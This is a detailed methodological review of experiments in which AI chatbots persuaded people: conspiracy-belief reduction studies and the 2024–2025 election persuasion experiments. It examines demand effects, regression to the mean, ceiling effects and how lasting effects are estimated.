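Quiz answers may be easier to change than political attitudes. A person who doesn't know the capital of Vanuatu can sensibly accept a confident partner's suggestion, whereas someone's view of immigration may be tied to their values and friendships. Liu and colleagues note that their quiz takers had little reason to distrust their partner in advance and risked little by changing their minds. The results show that an AI can change answers that people have a reason to get right, but they can't be used to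 estimate how much of a 10-point shift on a policy scale is sincere.

Researchers cannot reward participants for accurate answers to a policy question, because there is no correct opinion. To discourage participants from responding just to please them, researchers need to measure real actions, such as the petition signing that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, though people may also sign a petition to please the researcher.

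### Weighing the indirect defenses

Researchers who don't test for demand effects directly often point to other features of their design. The most common is an active control, which doesn't remove demand effects but has other uses. The control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026) chatted with an AI about travel. Half of the study's topics concerned interaction between people and chatbots, so the chat itself might have changed opinions. In *Just the Facts*, a control conversation on subjects such as cats versus dogs served to rule out drift in extreme first ratings.

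Comparing two persuaders is more useful. If people are equally polite after talking with an AI and with a human, the politeness cancels out:

measured advantage = (AI persuasion + politeness) − (human persuasion + politeness).

Some evidence suggests that participants are about as polite to an AI as to a human. In the quiz experiment, about half of the people with a human partner mistakenly believed their partner was an AI, and they followed the partner's advice about as often as those who guessed correctly. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, labeling the chatbot as an AI changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Comparing AI with human persuaders can support the claim that AI is more persuasive, but it cannot show how large the effect of either is.

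In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI moved people about 3 to 3.6 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model. Readers of a persuasive message can also tell which answer the author favors, so knowing the favored answer is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. But a long conversation could still make people more willing to give that answer.

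Researchers sometimes also show that participants changed only the belief the AI argued about. This is evidence against careless answering and against a tendency to agree with everything after a pleasant chat. It is weak evidence against answering to please the researcher, because a participant who wants to help knows which belief to adjust and has no reason to change the others. Changed answers to related questions that the conversation never mentioned would be more informative, provided that participants did not suspect the researchers of looking for such changes. As another check, some researchers who study conspiracy beliefs have had the AI discuss a conspiracy that really happened. If participants were merely giving the answers they assumed a study meant to reduce conspiracy beliefs would want, they should report less belief in that one too.

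The strongest argument that participants' attitudes really change is that part of the effect persists. Weeks after a conversation, participants may barely remember which side the AI took, so they should be less likely to give a polite answer than they were a minute after the last message. An effect that remains is therefore better evidence of real change than one measured immediately. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

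A follow-up can show only that the lasting part of an effect was persuasion. Suppose an effect is 10 points immediately and 4 points a month later. All 10 points may have been persuasion, 60% of which faded, or only 4 may have been persuasion, all of which lasted, while the other 6 came from participants trying to please the researcher. Both explanations predict the same averages. If participants are no longer answering to please the researcher by the follow-up, and persuasion has not grown in the meantime, at least 4 of the original 10 points were persuasion. In the longest follow-up so far, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, so under the same assumptions we can be sure only that at least 1.9 of the original points were persuasion.

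Even the change that lasts could partly reflect politeness, if people repeat an answer they remember. Someone who raised their rating from 50 to 60 to be helpful may recall the 60 a month later and give it again to seem consistent. The political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper tried to avoid this problem in a 2012 study of how long the framing of an issue affects opinion. Mummolo and Peterson report that the pair asked a key question only in the final survey, because participants might otherwise have felt pressure to keep their opinions stable.

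People probably don't remember exact positions on a 100-point scale for months. Many participants in Jordan and colleagues' study did not notice that their own answers had changed, which suggests that even recent answers are hard to recall. It is easier to remember "agree" on a 5-point scale, or which side one ended up on. Researchers can make participants less likely to repeat remembered answers by asking different questions about the same attitude at follow-up. They can also skip the rating right after the conversation for a random part of the sample, so that those participants have no polite answer to repeat. If the treatment effect at follow-up were as large in that group as among everyone else, remembered answers could not explain it.

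## Conspiracy beliefs two months after a conversation

In most experiments with a follow-up, much of the AI's effect has faded within weeks. The best-known exception is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth and had not recovered two months later.

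### From a participant's own words to a rating

In the first of the two main experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Each participant then rated their confidence in their sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). This method includes people whose favorite theory would not appear in a standard questionnaire, but it means participants rated different statements.

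The researchers excluded people who named no real conspiracy theory, rated their theory below 50, or said the AI had summarized it wrongly. About seven in ten qualified, and the analysis covered 774 Americans. Software assigned 60% of them to discuss their theory with the AI, which had received their reasons and rating. The other 40% talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Conversations lasted three rounds and averaged 8.4 minutes. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

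In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7) in the second experiment and 11.0 points in a supplementary experiment with less attentive survey takers.

Only the first experiment followed up with participants. Belief differed from the rating right after the conversation by 0.6 points after ten days and by 0.03 points after two months. The interval for the two-month difference runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points. Even if the effect had shrunk by 2.3 points, 14.5 points of the original 16.8-point change would remain, or 86%.

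According to the article, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. If they had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points, or 76% of the immediate effect. *Just the Facts*, which reuses some of these data, gives a lower completion rate for the first follow-up, about 78% in both groups. The 14% may count only people who missed both follow-ups. Because the two groups lost participants at nearly the same rate, dropout is unlikely to have created the lasting difference between them.

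*Science* attached a warning to the article in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they released corrected data in the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 and 1,346 people. The drop is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The detailed figures here come from the original article, so their decimals may change slightly.

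### What a fall of a fifth means

In the first experiment, belief among treated participants fell by 21%, but the average participant still leaned toward believing the theory. For example, a person who started at 80 would end at 63. The scale marks 75 as "probably true", so this person would move from slightly above "probably true" to about halfway between that and "uncertain".

Some people moved much further than the average of 16.8 points. After the conversation, 27.4% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so the AI moved about 25 in every 100 people to the "false" side. If each of them fell by 45 points, they would account for about 11 points of the average effect, and the other 75 would have moved by only about 7 points each. The effect was smaller among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview,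 at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4).

The AI-written sentence often included the participant's own evidence, which makes a drop in its rating harder to interpret. If someone rates the sentence "The moon landing was faked, as the waving flag shows," learning that a rod held up the flag could lower the rating even if they still think the landing was faked. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving the evidence out of the sentence for one group. Belief fell by 13.3 points in that group and by 10.9 points with the usual wording, so narrow concessions about the evidence probably don't explain the effect, though the test could have missed a difference of less than about 6 points. The effect also appeared in the 2024 data when belief was measured with a questionnaire about popular conspiracy theories. It was 12.0 points on the questionnaire's wording among the 303 participants whose theory closely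 resembled one of its items.

### Regression to the mean

Admitting only people who rate a theory at 50 or higher invites regression to the mean, the drift back toward the average that follows any selection by first rating. If the spread of ratings stays the same and there is no general shift, the expected fall is

(1 − r) × (average of the selected ratings − average of all ratings),

where r is the correlation between two ratings with no persuasion in between.

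The drift is visible in the first experiment, whose participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. The control group's ratings rose by 1.6 points on average. But for theories that a participant had first rated above 50, the control group's ratings fell by 3.3 points, although nobody had argued against those theories. These selected ratings initially averaged about 78, compared with about 39 for all ratings. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.87, that difference of about 39 points is enough to produce the gap of about 5 points between the two results, since (1 − 0.87) × 39 ≈ 5.

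The researchers selected people before assigning them to groups, so subtracting the control group's change removes this drift. The drift was small for theories that participants had described themselves. The control group's ratings of these theories fell by 1.0% in the first experiment and 2.9% in the second. People probably rate a theory they have just explained at length more consistently than one on a list.

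*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes a study by a separate team in which 29% of participants switched from a false political belief to a more accurate one after talking with ChatGPT. Every participant talked with ChatGPT and there was no neutral control group, so the 29% includes people who would have changed their answer anyway when asked again. That share could be considerable, since Jenke and King found that about a quarter of survey respondents change their answer when nothing has happened in between.

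### True conspiracies, other beliefs and intentions

About 1.2% of participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a CIA program of mind-control experiments. Belief in these conspiracies rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the interval is wide (−39 to 52) because only about two dozen people were involved. The change differed significantly from the change for false theories, by 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1). This difference could be evidence that participants weren't just being polite to the AI, since politeness should have lowered belief in true conspiracies too. But if the AI admitted that the program had existed, a polite participant had no reason to lower the rating.

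The ratings of the 15 well-known theories are more informative, because the AI had not argued against them. Ratings of the theories that participants initially believed fell by 6.1 points more in the treated group than in the control group. After two months the difference was 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4), or 88% of the immediate difference. Participants are unlikely to have remembered and repeated so many ratings two months later, though they could have guessed that the researchers hoped to reduce belief in conspiracy theories generally.

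In the second experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked participants what they intended to do. Treated participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (a standardized effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue against people who believed it (0.42). Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory fell by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Few people had planned to protest, so this measure had little room to fall. The researchers asked these questions only once, right after the conversation, and did not observe whether anyone unfollowed an account.

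### What the transcripts add to the ratings

The researchers published the conversations, and Brown, Wardle and Scales analyzed them in *'Stupid robot' or 'enlightening, smart technology'?* (2026), using statistical models and a close reading of how participants resisted the AI. In a companion article, *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026), Wardle, Brown and Scales report that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their conspiracy theory.

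Participants who gave the same rating twice could have had very different conversations. Some only said that they had not changed their minds. Others thought the AI was gullible, and one complained that it would "interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Another wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Some argued that liberals program all AI chatbots.

Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may strengthen a belief or make people distrust AI more generally. The belief scale can miss a strengthened belief, because anyone who started at 100 could not report being more convinced, and it does not measure distrust of AI. The quotations show that these reactions occurred, but not how common they were. In the 2024 analysis, every subgroup had an estimated average reduction in belief, ranging from 6.6 to 20.5 points, but some individuals could still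 have become more certain.

*Just the Facts* collected participants' explanations after the second rating, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, sorted 1,058 of them by theme. People whose belief had fallen mostly cited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. The others complained about shallow arguments, weak evidence or bias. The questions encouraged this contrast, since the researchers asked the first group what had persuaded them and the second group why the AI had not persuaded them.

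Even so, 15% of the people whose belief had fallen criticized the AI. The share was 22% among those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, and 6% among those whose belief fell further. Some people with smaller drops therefore had reservations that the ratings don't show.

### Replications and extensions

The immediate effect has held up well. *Just the Facts* used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and found that belief fell 13.1 points more than in the control group. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

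Most of the other extensions come from members of the original team:

- Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested 955 people and found similar reductions whether participants thought they were talking with an AI or a human expert.
- Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans.
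- Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.
- ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* presents a study supported by the Anti-Defamation League, an organization that fights antisemitism. ADL describes the reduction in belief as durable.

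Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the method can also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Changes of at least 40 points were more common when the AI argued against the theory (16% of participants) than when it promoted it (7%).

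Participants started out undecided, with ratings averaging 55, so their ratings had room to rise or fall. The experiment had no neutral conversation, but the two groups can partly serve as controls for each other. If ratings would have drifted upward by d points anyway, the true effects are 13.6 − d and 12.1 + d, which average about 12.9 points whatever the value of d.

The result also makes it less likely that participants in the 2024 study reported less belief because they wanted to seem sensible to scientists. That motive cannot explain why people report more belief in a conspiracy theory after an AI argues for it, although a wish to go along with the AI could explain both results.

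A later experiment in the series used the standard GPT-4o, instructed to make only accurate arguments. Belief in a theory then rose by only 4.6 points when the model promoted it, but still fell by 11.0 points when the model argued against it. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly when the model argued against a theory but changed little when it promoted one. Ratings and a task closer to behavior again gave different results, though the posts were never published.

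These experiments cannot show whether a belief induced by an AI would last two months, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, corrected the false claims in a second conversation immediately after the final measurements. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

### Why the effect may have lasted

One possible reason the change lasts is that conspiracy theories make factual claims, which evidence can refute. Someone who learns that a rod held up the flag on the moon loses a reason to believe the landing was a hoax, and may still reject that reason after forgetting the conversation. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens with the view that there is too much immigration. Evidence can correct the claim directly, but the view may also depend on identity or ideas of fairness.

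Facts clearly make the immediate effect larger. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, compared with 10.9 points in the usual conversation. Similarly, a meta-analysis reported by PsyPost found that scrutinizing details such as dates and numbers worked better than encouraging general skepticism. But facts alone do not seem to make an effect last. In the British policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that an AI persuaded best when it supplied many facts, yet more than half of the effect was gone after a month.

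Tailoring the rebuttal to the person may also help explain why the change lasts. Costello and colleagues argue that generic debunking fails because it doesn't address the evidence each believer finds convincing, and that people who think carefully about an argument change their minds more durably. Hopkins and colleagues found that tailored conversations reduced belief more than simply stating that the theory was wrong, but the two conditions differed in both facts and tailoring, so we can't tell which mattered. In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%), so most of the immediate benefit doesn't require a conversation. None of these comparisons measured whether the effect of a tailored argument lasts longer than that of a generic one.

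A third possibility is that the change lasts because participants hear few counter-arguments afterwards. People keep hearing arguments about a disputed policy from the news and from opponents, but someone who has started to doubt that the moon landing was faked may not hear that theory defended again for months. The corrections in the 2026 experiments fit this explanation, since they show that one opposing conversation can quickly reverse a change made by an AI. *Just the Facts* found no significant difference in the immediate effect between participants whose friends and family shared the theory and those whose friends and family did not, but such people would matter most later, when they could argue for the theory again. If this explanation is right, the effect should fade faster among participants who are close to other believers. A follow-up could test this by comparing them with more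 isolated believers.

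## The 2024 US election experiment: full scales and a follow-up a month later

Lasting persuasion is harder to achieve in a presidential campaign than on a private belief about the moon landing, because voters keep hearing both sides until election day. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024, and questioned them again about six weeks later. The team included Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the conspiracy experiments. *Nature* published the article with its peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, in which the referees question what the ratings mean and the researchers reply.

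### Two persuaders and no neutral group

Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong Harris) to 100 (strong Trump). They also rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and said what they would do if the election were held that day. The options included Harris, Trump, a third-party candidate and several reasons for not voting. They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them from a list of 19 and wrote about it.

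Software randomly assigned each person to a pro-Harris or a pro-Trump AI, which received their answers. The AI's second goal was to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to. After a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes, participants answered the three questions again.

Nobody had a neutral conversation, so the effect is the difference between the group that talked to a pro-Trump AI and the group that talked to a pro-Harris AI. If the pro-Trump AI moves its group from 45 to 46.4 and the pro-Harris AI moves its group from 45 to 43.6, the effect is 2.8 points, although each AI moved people by 1.4. Comparing the two groups can't show how much of the difference came from each AI.

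Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the instructions in the article's supplement, participants were told that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. This cover story could hide the purpose of the first rating, but not of the second.

### The size of the shift

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and one in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

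| Experiment | Groups compared | Effect in points (95% interval) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Pro-Trump AI and pro-Harris AI | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 2,306 |
| Canada | Pro-Poilievre AI and pro-Carney AI | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 766 |
| Poland | Pro-Nawrocki AI and pro-Trzaskowski AI | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 523 |
| Massachusetts, first rating 20 to 80 | "Vote yes" AI and "vote no" AI | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | 193 |
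| Massachusetts, first rating below 20 | "Vote yes" AI and neutral AI | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) | 99 |
| Massachusetts, first rating above 80 | "Vote no" AI and neutral AI | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) | 209 |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI. Another 764 Canadians and 1,595 Poles talked with versions that had to avoid facts, had to avoid personalization or had no detailed instructions.

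The rows are not directly comparable. The 10 points in Canada are the difference between two groups that talked to opposing AIs, each of which moved its own group by about 5 points. In Massachusetts, the 14.8 points are the effect of a single AI compared with a neutral conversation.

Press reports added figures that describe only the people who had the most room to move. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, writes that the chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The 3.9 points may also include some drift, since a person who starts near 100 can hardly move except down.

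The American effect was measurable only because the researchers asked about candidate preference before the conversation. Opinions of Harris and Trump were so stable that the first rating and the assigned AI together accounted for 94% of the variation in the final ratings, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. The standard error of the effect was 0.44 points. Without the first rating it would have been about

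0.44 / √(1 − 0.938) ≈ 1.8 points,

and the 95% interval would have run from about −0.6 to 6.3. The same 2,306 people would then have given no clear evidence that the AI had any effect.

Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons why the American effect was so much smaller. Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris. The United States has a two-party contest, while Canada and Poland have several parties. The American AI may also have sent mixed messages, because it had to both win over the other side's supporters and discourage them from voting.

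The Canadian and Polish experiments also help estimate how much of the effect could come from participants trying to please the researchers, known as demand effects. In one condition, the AI had to argue without facts or evidence. Its favored candidate was just as obvious to participants, but the effect fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland. If demand effects were equally strong with both versions of the AI, and the version without facts didn't push anyone away, they can explain at most 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. These limits are approximate because people may be more willing to give way to an AI that argues well.

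In Massachusetts, the researchers also asked about drugs other than psychedelics. Among people with moderate first ratings, the gap between the two AIs was 8.9 points on legalizing drugs in general, 5.3 points on synthetic drugs, and 2.6 points on cannabis, which was not statistically significant. This wider change is modest evidence of real persuasion, since people who were only being polite would have needed to change only their psychedelics rating. In the presidential experiment, by contrast, feelings toward Democrats and Republicans did not differ between the groups, and the intervals rule out a difference of more than about 1.2 points.

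### What the referees asked about the ratings

Two of the referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, objected in their signed report that the scale forces people to set one candidate against the other. They asked whether a rating of 80 means strong support for Trump and complete dislike of Harris, or full support for Trump and only partial dislike of Harris. A rating of 50 is even more ambiguous, because it could come from someone who likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. They also wondered whether the forced contrast makes the effect look larger.

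The researchers replied that a direct contrast gives the cleanest measure of the AIs' intended effect. They also pointed to the question about vote choice, which allowed people to choose a third candidate or nobody. The share who would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher (1.7 to 4.4) with the pro-Harris AI than with the pro-Trump AI, and the share who would vote for Trump was 2.2 points lower (1.0 to 3.4). Since these effects are about as large as the one on the scale, the researchers concluded that the scale had not inflated the result.

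That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the two measures use different units and similar numbers don't show that they are equally sensitive. The Polish experiment offers a better test, because participants said how they would vote both in a first round with many candidates and in a runoff between the top two. The pro-Nawrocki AI raised his share by 6.3 points in the first round (2.2 to 10.3) and by 13.3 points in the runoff (8.1 to 18.4). The effects for his opponent, Rafał Trzaskowski, were 9.5 points in the first round and 11.4 in the runoff. The intervals overlap, but the pattern fits the referees' suspicion that a choice between only two candidates produces larger effects.

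Another referee, who remained anonymous, asked whether small concessions matter. Someone who moves from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. The referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of 50, and suggested that the researchers say so if the number was very small.

The researchers agreed that moving people at the extremes differs from moving people in the middle, but they responded with vote-choice results and did not count how many people crossed 50 on the scale. The share choosing Harris rose 2.1 points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. In Canada, the difference between the two groups was 8.4 points for Mark Carney's party and 9.8 points for Pierre Poilievre's.

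These are net changes, so they understate how many people changed their answers. If three people in a hundred switch to Harris and one switches away, the net change is two, but four people have switched. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* quotes an estimate by David Rand, one of the senior authors, that roughly one in 25 American participants and one in 10 in Canada and Poland reported a different voting intention after the conversation. Some of them would probably have changed their answer without persuasion, but the experiments had no neutral group from which to estimate how many.

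A changed vote choice also doesn't always mean that a person switched sides. The AIs won votes about equally among their candidate's supporters and opponents. A supporter could add a vote only if they had previously planned to abstain or vote for a third party, or had not given an answer. Lin and colleagues suggest that the conversations persuaded some opponents and mobilized some supporters, and that the vote-choice figure includes both.

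The first referee pointed out that the researchers had observed no real behavior, such as turnout or donations. The researchers replied that they had deliberately avoided influencing the election, and had debriefed participants before election day for that reason. This is a good ethical reason, but the experiment still recorded only what participants said about voting. The researchers added a passage to the article acknowledging that it relied on self-reports.

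### Voters who were already certain to vote

A ceiling effect is easiest to see in the answers about voting. The median participant rated their likelihood of voting at 100, the maximum, before the conversation, so at least half of the sample could not report becoming more likely to vote.

Supporters of both candidates reported a higher likelihood of voting after a conversation with the AI that favored their candidate than after one with the AI that favored the opponent. The difference was 2.1 points among Harris supporters and 2.2 points among Trump supporters. The researchers also separated the people who had started at 100 from everyone else, in an analysis they had not planned in advance.

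| | Started below 100 | Started at 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris supporters | 5.16 (2.29 to 8.03) | 0.53 (0.09 to 0.98) | 2.13 |
| Trump supporters | 4.02 (1.15 to 6.88) | 0.80 (0.11 to 1.50) | 2.21 |

The overall effect is roughly an average of the two columns, weighted by the number of people in each. The published figures fit together if about 35% of Harris supporters and 44% of Trump supporters started below 100:

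0.35 × 5.16 + 0.65 × 0.53 ≈ 2.1

0.44 × 4.02 + 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 2.2

If 80% of the Harris supporters in the sample had started below 100, the average effect would have been 4.2 points, even with no change in the AI's effect on those who started below 100 or on those who started at 100. Average effects from different countries or elections can therefore differ simply because more people in one of them had already decided to vote.

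People who started at 100 could only stay there or go down, so the positive effect of 0.53 means that Harris supporters' ratings fell slightly less after they talked with the pro-Harris AI than after they talked with the pro-Trump AI.

The scale's ceiling may hide some persuasion, depending on how likely people who answer 100 are to vote. If they are certain to vote, nothing can make them more likely to do so, and the small measured effect is correct. But if they would stay home one time in five, an AI could make them more likely to vote without changing their rating.

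Splitting a sample by its first answers also invites regression to the mean, which can make results misleading, as in the Canadian data. After talking with the pro-Carney AI, Carney supporters who had started below 100 rated their likelihood of voting 5.4 points higher than before, while those who had started at 100 fell by 1.2 points. Much of the rise was probably drift that would have occurred with either AI, not mobilization of the undecided, because the difference between the pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre AIs among all Carney supporters was only 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7). Lin and colleagues attribute similar falls among Polish participants who started at 100 to regression to the mean. The American figures in the table are less vulnerable to this problem because they compare two randomly assigned groups with the same starting point.

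The candidate preference scale also has a ceiling. The researchers told the referees that most people who already favored the AI's candidate were at or very near the top. Nai and Vargiu suggested leaving out everyone who had no room to move. The researchers instead reported supporters and opponents separately, since all the opponents had plenty of room. In Massachusetts, they had avoided the problem by never assigning people with extreme views to an AI that argued for the same view.

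### Two ways to measure what remained

The follow-up survey ran from October 4 to November 2, 2024. Of the 2,306 participants, 1,936 (84%) completed it, on average 41 days after the conversation. People who had talked with the pro-Harris AI were about as likely to complete it as those who had talked with the pro-Trump AI.

Instead of the retained share, which compares group averages, Lin and colleagues preregistered a method that relates each person's change at follow-up to the same person's change right after the conversation:

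(t2 − t0) = a + b × (t1 − t0) + c × t0.

The value of b is 1 if everyone keeps all of their immediate change, and 0 if the immediate change doesn't predict where people stand later. For candidate preference, b was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44). Among people with the same first rating, those who had moved 10 points further toward a candidate during the conversation were on average 3.4 points closer to that candidate six weeks later. For stated likelihood of voting, b was 0.39 among Harris supporters and 0.44 among Trump supporters.

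The preregistered plan did not include the last term, the control for the first rating. The researchers added it because t0 appears on both sides of the equation. A person who accidentally answers too low at t0 will seem to have risen at both t1 and t2, which makes the two changes look related. The researchers describe the results without the control as virtually identical, but leaving it out raises b from 0.39 to 0.55 for Harris supporters' likelihood of voting.

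They also tested whether dropouts could explain the result by assuming, as in the conspiracy study, that everyone who did not return (16%) had gone back to their original answer. The coefficient for candidate preference fell to 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33). If dropouts had changed their ratings during the conversation about as much as everyone else, the expected coefficient would have been 0.29 (0.84 × 0.34). The lower result suggests that dropouts had moved more, in one direction or the other, than those who came back. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because some dropouts could have ended up further from the AI's candidate than where they started.

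The direct comparison of the groups gave a retained share of 26% for candidate preference. For likelihood of voting, it was 42% among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The 26% equals about 0.75 points on the scale. The reported p-value is above 0.1, so the 95% interval extends at least 0.9 points in either direction. As a share of the original effect, the interval runs from −5% or lower to 57% or higher. The results are therefore compatible with preferences returning completely to where they started, but also with more than half of the effect lasting.

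### The researchers' case for the regression

Lin and colleagues argue that comparing the groups directly wastes information. A participant whose attitude did not change during the conversation has no change to retain and only adds noise to the comparison. The researchers also point out that the groups could differ at follow-up for another reason, such as a "sleeper effect" that appears only later. They wanted to know how much of the immediate change remained, and the regression seems to measure that more directly.

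They supported this argument by simulating experiments with 500 to 2,000 participants, varying the size of the effect and the fraction that persisted, and running each of 400 combinations 1,000 times. The immediate effect was statistically significant in 83% of the combinations. At follow-up, the direct comparison was significant in only 41%, even though some of the effect always persisted. The regression estimate was significant in 85%, and on average its coefficient equaled the true persistence.

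The immediate effect was 2.9 points, and the follow-up had too few participants to reliably detect an effect about a quarter of that size. If ratings were no noisier at follow-up than right after the conversation, the experiment would have needed roughly 6,200 returning participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.75 points. It had fewer than a third of that number.

The researchers acknowledge that the regression is correlational, because they didn't randomly assign how far each person moved. Its results would be misleading if something other than the AI's arguments changed people's attitudes between t0 and t1 and was still present at t2. They consider this very unlikely, since the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart.

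However, eight minutes may be enough for someone to move toward Harris or Trump simply by thinking the matter through, whichever AI they were talking to. Before the conversation, participants had written about the issue or quality that mattered most to them and how the candidates differed on it. They then discussed it with the AI for three rounds.

### An example in which the regression fails

In this invented example, half of the participants talk with an AI that moves each of them up by 2 points, and half with an AI that moves each of them down by 2 points, so the treatment effect at t1 is 4 points. Each person also rethinks the question during the conversation and shifts by an additional amount unrelated to the AI's arguments. These additional shifts average zero in both groups and have a variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points). They are also unrelated to the first rating, so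 controlling for t0 makes no difference.

By the follow-up, the AI's influence has disappeared completely, while half of each person's own rethinking remains. The coefficient is the covariance of the two changes divided by the variance of the immediate change. The shifts of +2 and −2 have a variance of 4, so

b = (0 × 4 + 0.5 × 25) / (4 + 25) = 12.5 / 29 ≈ 0.43.

The two groups have the same average at follow-up, so none of the treatment effect remains, even though the regression suggests that 43% of it persisted.

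The coefficient b can also understate how much of the AI's influence persists. If that influence persists completely and the rethinking disappears, b is 4/29, or 0.14. In general, b is a weighted average of how much of each kind of change persists, with more weight on the larger kind. It is correct for the AI's influence only if both kinds fade at the same rate.

The simulations could not reveal this problem because they don't include this kind of change. They calculate a participant's rating at t1 by adding that person's treatment effect to the rating at t0. The effect varies from person to person, but any change between the two ratings counts as persuasion by definition.

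Random noise in the answers causes a similar error. Suppose that no one's opinion ever changes, but every answer misses the person's true position by a random amount of the same typical size. If true positions vary much more than these errors, b comes out at about 0.5, with or without the control for t0, because t0 and t1 are equally good guides to a person's true position and the best prediction of t2 is their average. A coefficient of 0.34 could therefore, in principle, arise without any lasting persuasion.

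The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters in the American experiment. The standard error of the immediate effect implies that individual ratings at t1 varied around their predicted values with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, or a variance of about 111. The AIs shifted ratings by an average of about 1.4 points in either direction, which contributes a variance of about 2. So less than 2% of the variation in people's changes comes from the average difference between the groups. The rest is a mixture of rethinking, noise and real differences in how strongly the AI persuaded each person, which can't be separated using these data. The coefficient of 0.34 mostly reflects how much of that mixture persisted.

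The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, in which the AI changes t1 and t1 changes t2. The estimated lasting effect on candidate preference was 0.82 points (0.44 to 1.38). As they explain, this analysis multiplies the immediate effect by b, so it depends on the same assumption. In the invented example, it would give a lasting effect of 4 × 0.43, or 1.7 points, when the true value is zero.

Random assignment separates the AI's influence from everything else that changes a person's mind, and only the direct comparison relies on it throughout. The direct comparison's estimate of 26% is not far from the other method's 34%, and both may well be measuring the same modest persistence. But the narrow interval around the 34% estimate makes the AI's lasting effect look more certain than the experiment can establish.

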